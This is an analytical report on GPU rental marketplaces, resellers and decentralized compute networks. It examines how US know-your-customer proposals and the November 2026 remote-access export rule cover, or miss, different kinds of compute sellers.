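# GPU rental marketplaces and decentralized compute networks as gaps in cloud know-your-customer rules

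## Renting AI chips and why governments want renters identified

Developers train and run most AI models on chips called graphics processing units (GPUs). GPUs are expensive, so many developers rent them over the internet instead of buying them. The US government has proposed that companies renting out these chips should identify their customers and report certain uses, much as banks must. Officials drafted the proposals with ordinary cloud companies in mind. But customers can also rent GPUs from small resellers, from websites that match strangers with spare machines, and from networks that pay chip owners in cryptocurrency tokens. If chips became cheap and plentiful, would sellers that no identification rule covers rent out more of them? And would falling prices lead the covered sellers to check customers less carefully?

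### How a rental works

Regulators call chip rental infrastructure as a service (IaaS), meaning that the seller supplies the hardware and the customer chooses what to run on it. A chatbot subscription isn't IaaS because the seller has already chosen the software. The test in the 2024 US proposal is whether the customer can run software "that is not predefined", according to *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

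A small rental takes minutes to set up. The customer opens an account on the seller's website, enters a payment method, and chooses the type and number of chips. The seller's system starts a machine in a data center, possibly on another continent, and sends back an address and login credentials. The customer then logs in remotely, installs programs, uploads data, runs the job and downloads the results. The seller charges by the hour for each GPU until the customer shuts the machine down.

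Big customers negotiate contracts instead. *AI* (Parekh, 2026) describes SpaceX renting chips to Anthropic and Google on terms that either side can end with 90 days' notice. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) mentions reservations of five to seven years in Southeast Asia. The law firm A&O Shearman notes that demand for the best GPUs has exceeded supply, so a smaller customer that wants a few of them, or wants them irregularly, can find them very costly to secure alone. Such customers rent from a company that pools many of them.

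Little in this process establishes who the customer is. The US Commerce Department asked in 2021 what cloud companies collect before they open an account. Commenters replied that practice varied, though companies normally required an email address and a payment method, according to the text of the 2024 proposal, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). (The bureau, BIS for short, is the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls.)

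### What the seller can see

The seller knows much more about quantity than about identity. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, point out that any provider of computing power has billing information and basic technical data on how customers use its hardware. It knows which chips a customer rented, how many and for how long, and from that it can work out the most computing the customer could have done. Take 1,000 GPUs, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, rented for 30 days, which is about 2.6 million seconds:

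1,000 × 10^15 × 2.6 million ≈ 2.6 × 10^24 operations

The true figure will be lower because no job keeps every chip at full speed, but the invoice and the chip's specifications give the maximum. In *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service*, a comment to the US government, Heim and Egan argued on the same grounds that sellers can already monitor and limit how much computing each customer gets.

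The purpose of the work is much harder to establish. A seller can ask, but Egan and Heim (2023) concede in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* that the seller would struggle to check the answer. Training a large model and running a finished one for its users (inference) both take a great deal of computing, so heavy use doesn't show which one a customer is doing. Some sellers also offer "confidential computing", technical protections that prevent the seller from looking at the customer's data.

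A year later, Heim and colleagues were more hopeful that sellers could tell large training runs from large-scale inference, judging that they could probably learn to do so using the kinds of technical data they already collect. But they did not think a seller could establish what data went into a model, or whether the developer ran a particular safety test, without access to the customer's code and data. Cloud companies generally say they do not monitor what customers run, partly to protect privacy, although Tan notes that they have the technical means. By default, then, a seller knows only the account, the bill and the amount of computing used, and the name on the account may be unverified.

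### The kinds of seller

Hyperscalers are the few largest cloud companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which rent out GPUs alongside other computing services. Neoclouds are newer cloud companies whose main business is renting out GPUs. A reseller rents out computing capacity that it has rented or bought from another provider. A peer-to-peer rental platform is a website whose operator matches customers with independent owners of GPUs, known as hosts, and takes a fee. A token-paid compute network handles matching and payment on a blockchain, and its hosts receive some or all of their pay in the network's own token.

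Neoclouds are the newcomers that have grown large. They had chips to offer when the hyperscalers ran short, and Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, chose to supply them. Revenue at CoreWeave, the best-known neocloud, rose from $15.8 million in 2022 to $1.9 billion in 2024, according to Activant Capital's *Neoclouds and the New Economics of AI Compute* (2026). Much of the sector's growth is funded with borrowed money, which worried investors in the autumn of 2026, according to The Information's *Neocloud Shakeout Looms, and Nvidia Has a Lot to Lose*.

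It is unclear how many chips the smallest sellers hold. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates who owns the world's AI computing power, puts chips it cannot assign to a large owner under "Other" and has no comprehensive breakdown of that category. Any claim about the share of capacity outside the big companies, including on peer-to-peer platforms, therefore relies on weak data.

Firms also move between these categories, and an AI startup can become a reseller without setting out to be a cloud company. In early December 2026, brokers described AI startups that had committed to more servers than they needed and were quietly looking for someone to take the excess, according to The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*. *Some AI Startups Rented Too Much GPU Power* (Faisal, 2026) reports that one of them earns tens of millions of dollars a month from its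 main business, so it was not liquidating. The servers cost money even between training runs, and renting them out recovers some of it.

Resale here means reselling capacity by the hour. The trade in used chips is a separate market, and it matters for identifying renters only when the buyer puts the chip up for rent.

When a reseller rents out computing time, the hardware's owner sees the reseller's account and the total hours, but only the reseller deals with the person who logs in. The Bureau of Industry and Security complained in 2024 that foreign resellers of American cloud services "might not track identity". If they don't, nobody can provide a customer's name when investigators legally demand it.

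### Know-your-customer rules

A know-your-customer (KYC) rule legally requires a seller to establish who its customer is. Governments first developed such rules for banks, to make money laundering and terrorist financing harder. The bank first collects the customer's name, address and identity number or, for a company, its registration details and the names of the people who own or control it. It then verifies those details against documents and official registers. After that, it monitors the account while it is open and reports suspicious activity to the government. US law also requires banks to assess risk and examine riskier customers more closely.

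Egan and Heim want know-your-customer rules for computing power, but they acknowledge that such rules have had a mixed record in banking. From 1972 to 1985, regulators did not enforce the reporting duties in the US Bank Secrecy Act, and banks largely failed to comply. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 led to a sharp rise in reports, but also to more evasion by customers. Because banks had to report transactions above $10,000 in a day, some people broke large sums into smaller ones, a practice called structuring. Compliance is also expensive. One estimate put the cost of all financial-crime compliance at US institutions at $40.7 billion in 2022.

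The case for applying know-your-customer rules to computing power is that its sellers are well placed to enforce them. Training the most capable models takes so much hardware that many developers rent it, and a seller with enough of that hardware can know who is trying to train one. Rentals also allow more flexible control than sales, because a seller can end a customer's access at any moment, while a government cannot recall a chip that has been exported. Sellers already keep usage records for billing, so Egan and Heim could propose checking only customers above a set amount of computing, without asking anyone to read private data.

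Heim and colleagues add that supervision should be easier than in banking because far fewer companies can support the training of frontier models than there are banks. This is true of hyperscalers and the larger neoclouds, but much less true of a market in which thousands of hosts each offer a few machines. If useful amounts of capacity moved to such a market, one of the main arguments for the banking model would be weaker.

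The analogy with banking is also loose when it comes to monitoring. A GPU seller sees how much compute a customer uses but has to guess what it is for, whereas a bank sees the amount of a payment and usually where the money went.

### Three different aims

Officials have wanted renters identified for three reasons, often without separating them. The 2024 proposal, for example, combines all three. Its title and original legal basis concern malicious cyber activity, it would also require reporting of the training of large AI models, and Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, named competition from China as a particular focus, as ITPro's *US proposes new ‘know-your-customer’ restrictions on cloud providers* reported. Each aim requires different information about different customers, so a seller that leaves a serious gap for one aim may matter little for another.

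The oldest reason for identifying renters is to stop malicious cyber activity, and it dates to a US executive order of January 2021. Foreign hackers rent American servers, use them to steal data or spy, and then move quickly to new ones. Investigators want to find the real person behind an account, often after the event. The amount of computing hardly matters, since an intruder may need only one cheap machine for a few days, so a rule that applied only to very large customers would do almost nothing to stop them. Some commenters on the government's early plans doubted that even a broad rule would work, arguing that capable hackers would get around identity checks.

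Enforcing export controls requires knowing a customer's nationality and ownership. The United States restricts the sale of advanced chips to China, but a Chinese company can rent them abroad and use their computing power without possessing them. Tan cites a Wall Street Journal report that INF Tech, a Shanghai startup, used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data center, which was legal at the time. The Bureau of Industry and Security said in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (November 2026) that its new remote access rule is meant to close this route. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that whether the rule applies depends on where the customer or its ultimate parent company has its headquarters. The account holder's name is not enough to establish this, because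 a shell company can hide where its parent is based.

The remaining aim is to detect large training runs. A government that knows who is training a very capable model can ask about its risks before the developer releases it, and has some warning if an unknown group suddenly reaches the frontier. For this aim, the amount of computing matters more than the customer's nationality, at least to Egan and Heim, who thought the same scheme could support safety rules for American developers. The 2024 proposal, by contrast, dealt only with foreign customers. Egan and Heim also accepted that a computing threshold would miss some dangerous work, because specialized models that needed little computing had already raised concerns about biological and chemical weapons by 2023.

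Export controls can conflict with oversight of training, because they aim to shut certain customers out, while oversight works only on customers who stay. Tan reports an argument that US intelligence agencies may be able to track Chinese developers' progress while those developers rent from American clouds, and that a ban would end this. Nobody outside the agencies can say how useful that is. Egan and Heim opposed a blanket ban, arguing that Chinese customers would turn to their own country's chips or find computing elsewhere. They might find it through sellers that don't check identities.

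### What a glut would be

A glut is a period when there is more GPU capacity than customers will rent at prices that cover the cost of buying it. Falling rents alone do not amount to a glut, because rents that rose very high during a shortage can fall a long way and still cover the cost of the chips.

As of early December 2026, investors and analysts are discussing a possible glut. The technology news site The Information, quoted by Parekh, wrote in late November that investors had worried about one for months "without much evidence of such a surplus". New evidence came from a report by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry, which found early signs of a wider cooling in rental prices and pointed to cuts by SpaceX. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* went further and described a "sudden overhang of supply" in recent weeks.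 According to *SemiAnalysis重磅报告来袭！美国芯片或会过剩 已看到价格降温迹象*, a Chinese-language summary by 马 (2026), SemiAnalysis thinks new export rules and growing output of rival chips could together produce a surplus in the United States, but does not think demand for AI computing has fallen sharply.

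## Which sellers the identification proposals cover

A surplus of chips would matter most for oversight if it ended up with sellers that are not required to ask who is renting. The US Bureau of Industry and Security detailed such a requirement in a proposed rule published on January 29, 2024. Its definitions would cover one person in Ohio renting out a few machines but not a foreign company renting out thousands. No official source shows the rule in force, and part of its legal basis no longer exists.

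### Two executive orders, one of them revoked

The bureau wrote the proposal to carry out two presidential orders. Executive Order 13984, which Donald Trump signed on January 19, 2021, directed the Commerce Secretary to propose rules requiring American IaaS providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and keep records on them. It also authorized "special measures," which let the Secretary bar or restrict accounts held by a particular foreign person, or by people in a particular country, after finding reasonable grounds to connect them with malicious cyber activity. Executive Order 14110, which Joe Biden signed on October 30, 2023, called for rules requiring American providers to make their foreign resellers verify customers too, and to tell the government when a foreign person rented computing power to train a large AI model.

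Trump revoked Order 14110 when he returned to office in January 2025, but he left his own earlier order, Order 13984, in place. The revocation removed the presidential instruction behind the reseller duty and the training reports. The instruction to verify the foreign customers of American providers remained, as did the special measures and the power to grant exemptions. Days before he took office, the White House's *Message to the Congress on Strengthening and Promoting Innovation* (2025) had listed Order 13984 among the amendments to the national emergency over cyberattacks that Barack Obama declared in 2015.

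It is arguable how much of the reseller duty ended with Order 14110. Order 13984 calls for procedures to verify any foreign "lessee or sub-lessee" of American services, and someone who rents from a foreign reseller closely resembles a sub-lessee. The bureau's draft regulations also cite Order 13984, but not Order 14110, in their list of legal authorities. A future Commerce Department could try to base a reseller duty on Order 13984's wording, but it would have to explain why the bureau attributed that duty to Order 14110 in 2024. Restoring the training reports would probably require a new order or a statute, because nothing in the bureau's account of Order 13984 concerns AI training.

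The Bureau of Industry and Security took public comments on its proposed rule until April 29, 2024. A proposed rule binds nobody until the agency publishes a final version, and the bureau expected to give companies up to a year after that to comply. In February 2026 frtracker, an independent website that follows federal rulemaking, listed no final rule matching the proposal. A month earlier a congressman had drafted a bill ordering the Commerce Department to impose much the same duty, which suggests that companies didn't already have it. This evidence is indirect, and it doesn't show whether the bureau has dropped the proposal or still plans to finish it. The proposal is still worth reading closely because anyone drafting a new duty is likely to start from its definitions.

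### Who counts as a provider

Most of the duties fall on a "US IaaS provider" of "US IaaS products", so a seller must meet both definitions. IaaS includes rented storage and networks as well as processing power. An IaaS product is a US product if a US person owns it or it operates on US territory. A US IaaS provider is any US person that offers an IaaS product. US persons include citizens, permanent residents, companies organized under US law (with their foreign branches) and "any person located in the United States".

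These definitions do not mention GPUs or set a minimum amount of computing power, so they cover cheap virtual servers and free trials as well as training clusters. The Bureau of Industry and Security also read the definition to include proxy services and content delivery networks, which store copies of websites close to their visitors. That breadth suits the aim of catching hackers. The proposal also does not exempt sellers for being small. The bureau considered such an exemption but rejected it, arguing that attackers could use even a small provider to harm the wider network.

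The definitions cover fewer sellers abroad. Several companies and groups commenting on the government's early plans argued that covering American companies' foreign subsidiaries would exceed Order 13984, and the bureau agreed to leave those subsidiaries out. Foreign branches are still covered because a branch is legally part of the American company. An American cloud company's data center in Singapore could therefore fall inside or outside the rule, depending on which corporate entity runs it and sells its capacity.

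### Five sellers tested against the text

The table applies the 2024 wording to five kinds of seller.

| Seller | Covered? | Words that decide |
|---|---|---|
| American hyperscaler | Covered | "any United States person that offers any Infrastructure as a Service product" |
| US reseller | Covered | The same words, which the bureau reads to include US resellers |
| Foreign reseller of US capacity | Covered through its American supplier as drafted; unclear since the revocation of Order 14110 | "foreign reseller", a term taken from Order 14110 |
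| Foreign company renting out its own chips abroad | Not covered | It is not a "United States person" |
| US resident renting out eight GPUs | Covered when renting directly to customers; unclear when renting through a platform | "any person located in the United States" and "offers" |

US resellers would include companies whose main business is something else. For example, the AI startups that were looking for someone to take their spare servers in December 2026 would become providers as soon as they rented those servers out. To reduce the work, the bureau would let a reseller adopt the identification program of the company it rents from, if that company agrees. The bureau was very unsure how many firms its proposal would cover. It counted about 25 core providers, then added all 1,812 telecommunications resellers in the census data to get an upper limit of 1,837, but noted that most of the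 added firms probably don't resell computing.

The proposal would reach foreign resellers through their American providers, since the resellers are not US persons. The provider would have to make sure that each foreign reseller had a written identification program, and certify that program to the government every year. If there was evidence that a reseller was not running its program, the provider would have to take steps to close the reseller's account. It would have to end the relationship within 30 days if it knew that the reseller had not fixed the problem.

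The reseller duty gets weaker with each additional reseller. If a second foreign firm rents capacity from the first and rents it out again, the American provider has no contract with the second firm and may not know it exists. The draft applies to providers that "contract with, enable, or otherwise allow" foreign resale, and lawyers could dispute whether "enable" covers this case. The bureau could not estimate the number of foreign resellers, because American providers treat that information as confidential. If the reseller duty ended with Order 14110, the government could still use the special measures once it had issued rules for them. It could then cut off a named foreign seller whose services hackers had used repeatedly, but only after investigating.

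The proposal doesn't cover a foreign company that owns its chips and rents them out from its own country, even if an American company designed every chip, because the definitions depend on who the seller is and where the machines run. If the same company puts its chips in a data center in Texas, the service becomes a US product, but the duty applies only if a US person offers it. An American subsidiary would qualify as a US person. A foreign company without one would qualify only if having machines or staff in Texas makes it a person "located in" the United States, and the draft doesn't explain that phrase.

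The draft defines "person" as an individual or an entity, so a resident with eight GPUs who rents a machine directly to a customer in Brazil would need a written identification program. The resident would have to notify the government before opening the first foreign account and certify the program every year afterwards. The bureau does not seem to have had such people in mind, since its calculations assumed that each firm would open between 100 and 1,000 covered accounts a year. A clause requiring programs to suit the provider's size would help a little. For owners who rent through a platform, the draft doesn't settle whether the owner or the platform offers the service.

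As written, the proposal covers small American sellers thoroughly, but officials might not be able to find thousands of individual hosts and enforce these duties against them. A seller's location and legal form create much larger gaps in coverage than its size does.

### Working out who is foreign

The duty to verify applies only to foreign customers, but a seller can't tell which customers are foreign without asking everyone. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's draft, each program would need a procedure for deciding whether a customer is a US person, and the seller would have to use reasonable diligence to check any customer's claim to be one. If the seller found that the customer and all its owners were US persons, the rest of the rule would no longer apply to that account. It would apply again if the customer gained a foreign owner or resold capacity to a foreigner.

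Anyone located in the United States is a US person, including a Chinese citizen renting GPUs from an apartment in Chicago. An American citizen in Berlin is one too. For companies, the seller has to look at the beneficial owners, the individuals who exercise "substantial control" over the company or hold at least 25 percent of it. If one man in Shanghai owns a company registered in Delaware, the seller has to verify him.

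The American subsidiary of a big Chinese company with many shareholders is a harder case. There may be no individual who owns 25 percent of it, and the seller must then judge who has substantial control, a term that the bureau asked the public to help define. This matters most for export controls, which depend on where the parent company is headquartered. The draft requires the names of individual owners and the jurisdiction where the customer is organized, but not the location of the parent's headquarters.

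### What the seller would collect, check and keep

The written procedure is called a customer identification program. Before opening an account for a foreign customer, the seller would have to obtain at least:

- the customer's full legal or business name and address, and the places from which it will use the service;
- for a company, the jurisdiction whose law governs it and the names of its beneficial owners;
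- the means and source of payment, such as a card number or a cryptocurrency wallet address;
- an email address and telephone number;
- the internet addresses from which the customer uses or administers the account, with the date and time of each access.

The list includes more than the email address and payment method that sellers normally collect, though the bureau believed that many sellers already held the rest. It leaves out the identity number that banks ask for, which the bureau dropped after feedback from commenters because it judged such a check too burdensome and unnecessary.

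The seller would then verify the details using documents, other methods or both, until it had a "reasonable belief" that it knew the customer's true identity. The draft does not require any particular document or method. Each seller would choose procedures that match its own risks, so two sellers could both comply while checking very differently. One clause calls for verification before the account opens, but another lets sellers set terms on which customers may use an account while verification continues, perhaps with restricted access or closer monitoring. Under that second clause, a renter who needs one machine for two days could be finished with it before verification is complete.

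If verification failed, the program would have to specify when the seller should refuse the customer, monitor the account or close it. For two years after the account was closed or last used, the seller would keep the information, a copy or description of any document it relied on, and a note of how it resolved discrepancies.

Sellers would keep customer files until investigators made a legal demand for them, but would routinely give the government information about their programs. Each annual certification would include the number of customers, a list of foreign resellers and details of foreign accounts that the seller could not verify. Officials could demand a copy of any program within ten days, carry out their own assessments or ask for an audit. The bureau estimated that the rule would cost the industry between about $270,000 and $171.7 million a year, depending mostly on how many firms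 it covered.

A provider could apply for an exemption from the identification program if it ran an approved program to detect and stop abuse. That program would look for warning signs such as suspicious identity details or unusual account activity. The Commerce Secretary would consult the defense, justice, homeland security and intelligence chiefs before deciding, and could withdraw the exemption at any time. Voluntary cooperation with police and membership of an industry consortium for sharing data would count in a provider's favor. Some commenters had opposed any exemptions as contrary to the purpose of Order 13984. An exemption would probably suit large companies with security teams, although the bureau wanted the consortium to give smaller providers tools and expertise.

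### Training reports and penalties

Even an exempt provider would have had to report any transaction that "results or could result" in a foreign person training a large AI model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks. The Bureau of Industry and Security left the technical definition of such a model to later notices, so the proposal contains no computing threshold. A provider would have had to report once it had "knowledge", which the draft defines to include awareness of a high probability of such a transaction. Deliberately avoiding the facts would not have been a defense.

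The provider would have 15 days to send the government the customer's identity and payment details, an estimate of the operations involved, the expected start and finish dates, and the chip model. It would also report how the trained model was protected against theft and any security breaches in the past four years. A foreign reseller would report to its American supplier within 15 days, and the supplier would pass the report on within 30 days of the transaction.

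Some of the bureau's worked examples go beyond ordinary rental. In one, an American cloud company invests in a foreign AI developer and pays partly in computing credits. The transaction is reportable if the investor has reason to believe the developer will use the credits to train such a model. In another, an American company trains a model for a foreign client on machines housed in a third company's building. The company doing the training has to report, and the example puts no duty on the building's owner. The rest of the draft likewise places responsibility mostly on the company that deals with the customer.

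The civil penalty for breaking any part of the rule could reach $250,000 per violation (adjusted for inflation) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. A host who earned a few hundred dollars from an unverified foreign customer would therefore face the same civil maximum as a company that earned $100,000. A willful violation would be a crime, with a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison.

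### Customer checks as a condition of buying chips

A separate policy covers one kind of seller that the 2024 proposal leaves out, the foreign company with its own chips. Until January 2026, US officials presumed they would refuse licences to export advanced chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on January 15, allows some applications to be considered case by case. The chips must score below 21,000 on total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the bit length of the numbers it works on. For example, a chip that performs 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers scores 16,000. The policy also limits memory speed, and Nvidia's H200 falls within both limits.

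Several of the conditions concern people who would use the chips remotely. The exporter must obtain a description of the Chinese buyer's know-your-customer procedures and submit it to the bureau. It must also confirm that military users and certain blacklisted parties will not get remote access, and list the intended rental customers that are located in China, Russia or six other places, or whose ultimate parent company has its headquarters there. If the buyer rents the chips out, it needs the bureau's permission to pass the weights of models trained on them (the numbers that make up each model) to any user not named in the licence.

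These conditions explicitly cover parent companies, which the 2024 proposal doesn't, but they set no minimum information for the buyer to collect and no standard for verifying it. The exporter makes the certifications, often relying on what the buyer has told it, although the bureau promises routine checks on their accuracy. A data center with a few long contracts can list its intended users, but a company that rents by the hour to anyone who signs up could hardly do so in advance.

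The policy also covers only licensed exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. It places no conditions on a reseller in Europe, a host in Ohio, or a Chinese firm that never applies for such a licence. The remote access rule of November 2026 deals with Chinese customers who rent chips elsewhere.

### A bill to permit reporting

A lighter approach before Congress, the *Cloud Security Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would let cloud companies voluntarily tell the Commerce Department when they suspect a customer of working for a foreign adversary. According to *Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole* (Office of Josh Gottheimer, 2026), current law generally prohibits cloud companies from disclosing customers' content or records to the government, so a company that reports such a suspicion takes a legal risk. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and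 John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House's committee on China, announced the bill on June 26, 2026. The House record dates its introduction to June 30 and shows its referral to the Judiciary Committee.

The sponsors have described the bill in conflicting ways. The Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar, Gottheimer Lead Bipartisan Legislation To Close Loophole* (2026) quotes Moolenaar as saying the bill would "require" cloud platforms to protect their products by verifying users' identities. But the same announcement describes the bill as giving providers tools to flag suspicious behavior, and the bill's official title mentions only exceptions for notifying the government. Moolenaar's remark fits Gottheimer's earlier draft much better and may be left over from it. That draft, *To require know your customer rules for United States cloud computing companies* (U.S. House of Representatives,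 2026), dated January 11, would have ordered the Commerce Department to issue rules within 180 days making American providers verify their foreign customers. Providers would also have had to alert intelligence agencies and the federal cybersecurity agency when they found a customer linked to a listed foreign entity.

Permission to report is only useful to a seller that has some idea who its customer is. A large cloud company with a security team may notice that a supposedly Malaysian customer is working for a firm in Shenzhen. A small reseller that has only an email address and a card number would rarely have anything to report, and the bill would not require it to find out more.

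### Other countries

Foreign sellers outside the American proposal might still have duties under their own countries' rules. In *Comment on BIS Request for Comment*, Jacob Feldgoise and Hanna Dohmen, researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, called the identification requirement an important step despite its limits. But they advised the bureau to hold back the training reports until it had persuaded allies to adopt complementary rules, because otherwise a developer could avoid a report by training its model with a provider in an allied country. Some commenters had already warned the bureau in 2021 that the special measures could send foreign customers to companies based outside the United States.

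India has a duty that resembles the American identification proposal. In April 2022 its national cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, directed data centers, cloud companies and virtual-server providers to record customers' validated names, addresses and contact numbers, along with who owns each customer and why it is hiring the service. Providers must keep these records for at least five years. The directions target cyber incidents and don't require anything like the training report. They apply to domestic and foreign customers alike, so an Indian provider doesn't have to determine whether customers are foreign before checking their identities.

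## The November 2026 US rule on remote access and its size threshold

The 2024 identification proposal would have done little about the largest known rentals of American chips to Chinese companies. The sellers were mostly foreign firms, which the proposal leaves out, and they already knew their customers' identities. US law generally allowed these rentals until November 19, 2026, when the remote access rule took effect. The rule requires a licence above a threshold equal to about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A small host is far below that threshold on its own, so the rule's effect on rental platforms depends largely on whether separate hosts' machines count together.

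### Why renting was not an export

Export controls traditionally apply when a controlled item, such as a chip or a program, goes to a foreign country or a foreign person. A cloud customer uses the chip but never receives it. In October 2008 a company asked the US government whether the controls covered cloud computing. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) answered in an advisory opinion the following January that supplying computing capacity was not subject to the export rules. The company had also asked whether it needed to find out its customers' nationality, but if the service was outside the export rules, those rules gave the company little reason to do so.

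The Bureau of Industry and Security (2014) restated this position when asked about online stores whose customers run software without downloading it. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert by the law firm Wiley, the bureau did not consider this an export as long as the foreign user could not download the software and did not otherwise receive code, a licence key or controlled technology.

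As a result, a company headquartered in China needed a licence to receive an advanced chip in any country, but it could rent thousands of the same chips from a Malaysian firm without one. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that the bureau could have restricted such rentals earlier by attaching conditions to its chip export licences, and suggests that officials did not do so because they did not yet consider remote access an imminent threat.

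### The leases this allowed

Megaspeed, a cloud company registered in Singapore, shows how large the leases became. Thairath Online, retelling a Bloomberg investigation, reports that Megaspeed imported about 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. Bloomberg took the figures from Malaysian and Indonesian customs data. More than half of the chips belonged to the Blackwell series, then Nvidia's latest.

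Megaspeed put the chips in Southeast Asian data centers and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba lent Megaspeed money and took its Malaysian business as collateral. SemiAnalysis's *MegaSpeed* (Nanos, Nishball and Patel) calls Alibaba Megaspeed's primary customer and adds that the reviewers could not get access to any Megaspeed service to test.

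US officials also suspect that some of Megaspeed's chips ended up in China, which would have been illegal. When Nvidia audited the company in late 2025, it found about 86,000 chips but not the other 50,000. Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all of them after visiting more warehouses, and Megaspeed denies smuggling. After the US investigation began, Megaspeed's landlord at a Malaysian site ended its contract and gave 68.4 megawatts of power capacity to another cloud company, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bain Capital's data center unit removes disgraced tenant*. The smuggling allegation is separate from the rentals. Chips physically moved to China are a matter for customs and export enforcement, since checking who rents the remaining chips would not find them.

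The INF Tech lease was smaller, and its supply chain is easier to follow. According to the Wall Street Journal's account, retold in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs*, Nvidia sold the chips to Aivres, a partner that builds servers. A company in Jakarta operated 32 racks of those servers, each holding 72 chips (2,304 in total), and rented them to INF Tech.

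ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, used the same server builder for a far bigger project. In March 2026 the Journal reported that ByteDance was working with Aolani Cloud, a Southeast Asian firm, to deploy about 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Malaysia, according to The Online Citizen's *ByteDance deploying 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Malaysia* (2026). The hardware could cost more than $2.5 billion. Similar leases may have existed outside Southeast Asia. Introl's *Remote Access Security Act* mentions contracts worth $1.2 billion between Tencent and a Japanese provider for 15,000 Blackwell chips, but this figure is less reliable than the others because it comes from a vendor's own blog.

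A lender, landlord or chip supplier would ask who is behind a $2.5 billion deployment long before the servers arrived, so identifying the customer does not require a passport check. An identification rule would have given investigators accurate records of customers who were not breaking the law. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power, and the rented part existed because renting was legal.

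### What now needs a licence

The Bureau of Industry and Security announced the rule on November 15, 2026, and said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never before seen the bureau issue a rule it had not written itself.

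The new export control (15 CFR 744.24) applies to exports and transfers of chips, although news reports often describe it as treating remote access itself as an export. A company needs a licence to export covered chips, send them from one foreign country to another, or transfer them within a foreign country if it knows that a data center will use them to provide a large amount of computing power to certain customers.

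Morrison Foerster lists the covered items as the advanced chips and the computers containing them that already needed a licence for China (classes 3A090 and 4A090 on the US control list), along with related software and technology. High-bandwidth memory sold on its own is not included. Most gaming cards fall outside these classes because they are slower and their makers do not sell them for data centers. The rule also removes an exception that usually exempts foreign-made products from US export law if they contain only a small share of controlled American content, so a covered chip stays covered inside a foreign-made server.

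A change of use can also trigger the requirement. Suppose a data center in Germany buys 1,000 H100s to serve European banks, then two years later rents them all to a developer in Beijing. Export law treats a new end use or end user within the same country as a transfer, so the data center would then need a licence. The same rule applies to a firm that bought its chips secondhand.

The bureau will review licence applications case by case, so a licence is possible. It has also exempted "commercial recommender systems", such as software that chooses products for online shoppers or videos for social media users. Alibaba and ByteDance both run enormous systems of this kind. The exemption depends on what the customer does with the chips, which is what a seller finds hardest to see. A data center owner that relies on the exemption has to either trust the customer's description of its work or insist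 on much closer access to that work than cloud companies normally have.

### Chips sent to five countries

The same document adds a separate requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk of diversion. Sending covered chips to any of these countries now requires a licence, regardless of who will rent them, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States and the exporter files certain reports. Unlike section 744.24, this requirement has no size threshold. A small reseller in Kuala Lumpur therefore needs a licence to buy one new eight-chip server, while a reseller in Tokyo would need one only if it were going to serve large Chinese customers.

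The Biden administration had planned to license chip exports almost everywhere. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, set different terms for different groups of countries and would also have controlled the weights of some advanced models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and the November 2026 document formally rescinds it. Much of the world therefore has no licence requirement based on destination alone, and the remote access control is the main restriction there.

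### Judging the customer

Section 744.24 applies to customers that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent company is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. These countries include China, and US export law treats Hong Kong as part of China. A Singaporean subsidiary of a company in Hangzhou is covered even if all its staff and directors live in Singapore. The control also covers "direct or indirect access", so it still applies to a data center that knowingly serves a Chinese customer through a reseller.

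A company's headquarters can be hard to locate. When New York Times reporters visited Megaspeed's Singapore office in 2025, they found two employees and heard that most of its directors were based in China. Grunewald says the firm looked almost like a Chinese company. The rule's text, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), tells data centers and chip exporters to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including any direct or indirect ownership or control from the listed countries. Ownership may reveal ties to those countries that a registered address conceals. But the licence requirement depends on where a company is headquartered, so a company in Singapore with a large Chinese shareholder and real Singaporean management could fall outside it.

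The rule applies only if the party moving or transferring the chips has "knowledge" of the prohibited use, which can include deliberate ignorance. The general definition in section 772.1 of the export regulations covers awareness of a high probability that something is true, and officials can infer that awareness when a person consciously disregards known facts or willfully avoids learning them. A data center owner that declines to ask who is behind a new company renting 2,000 chips would have a weak defense.

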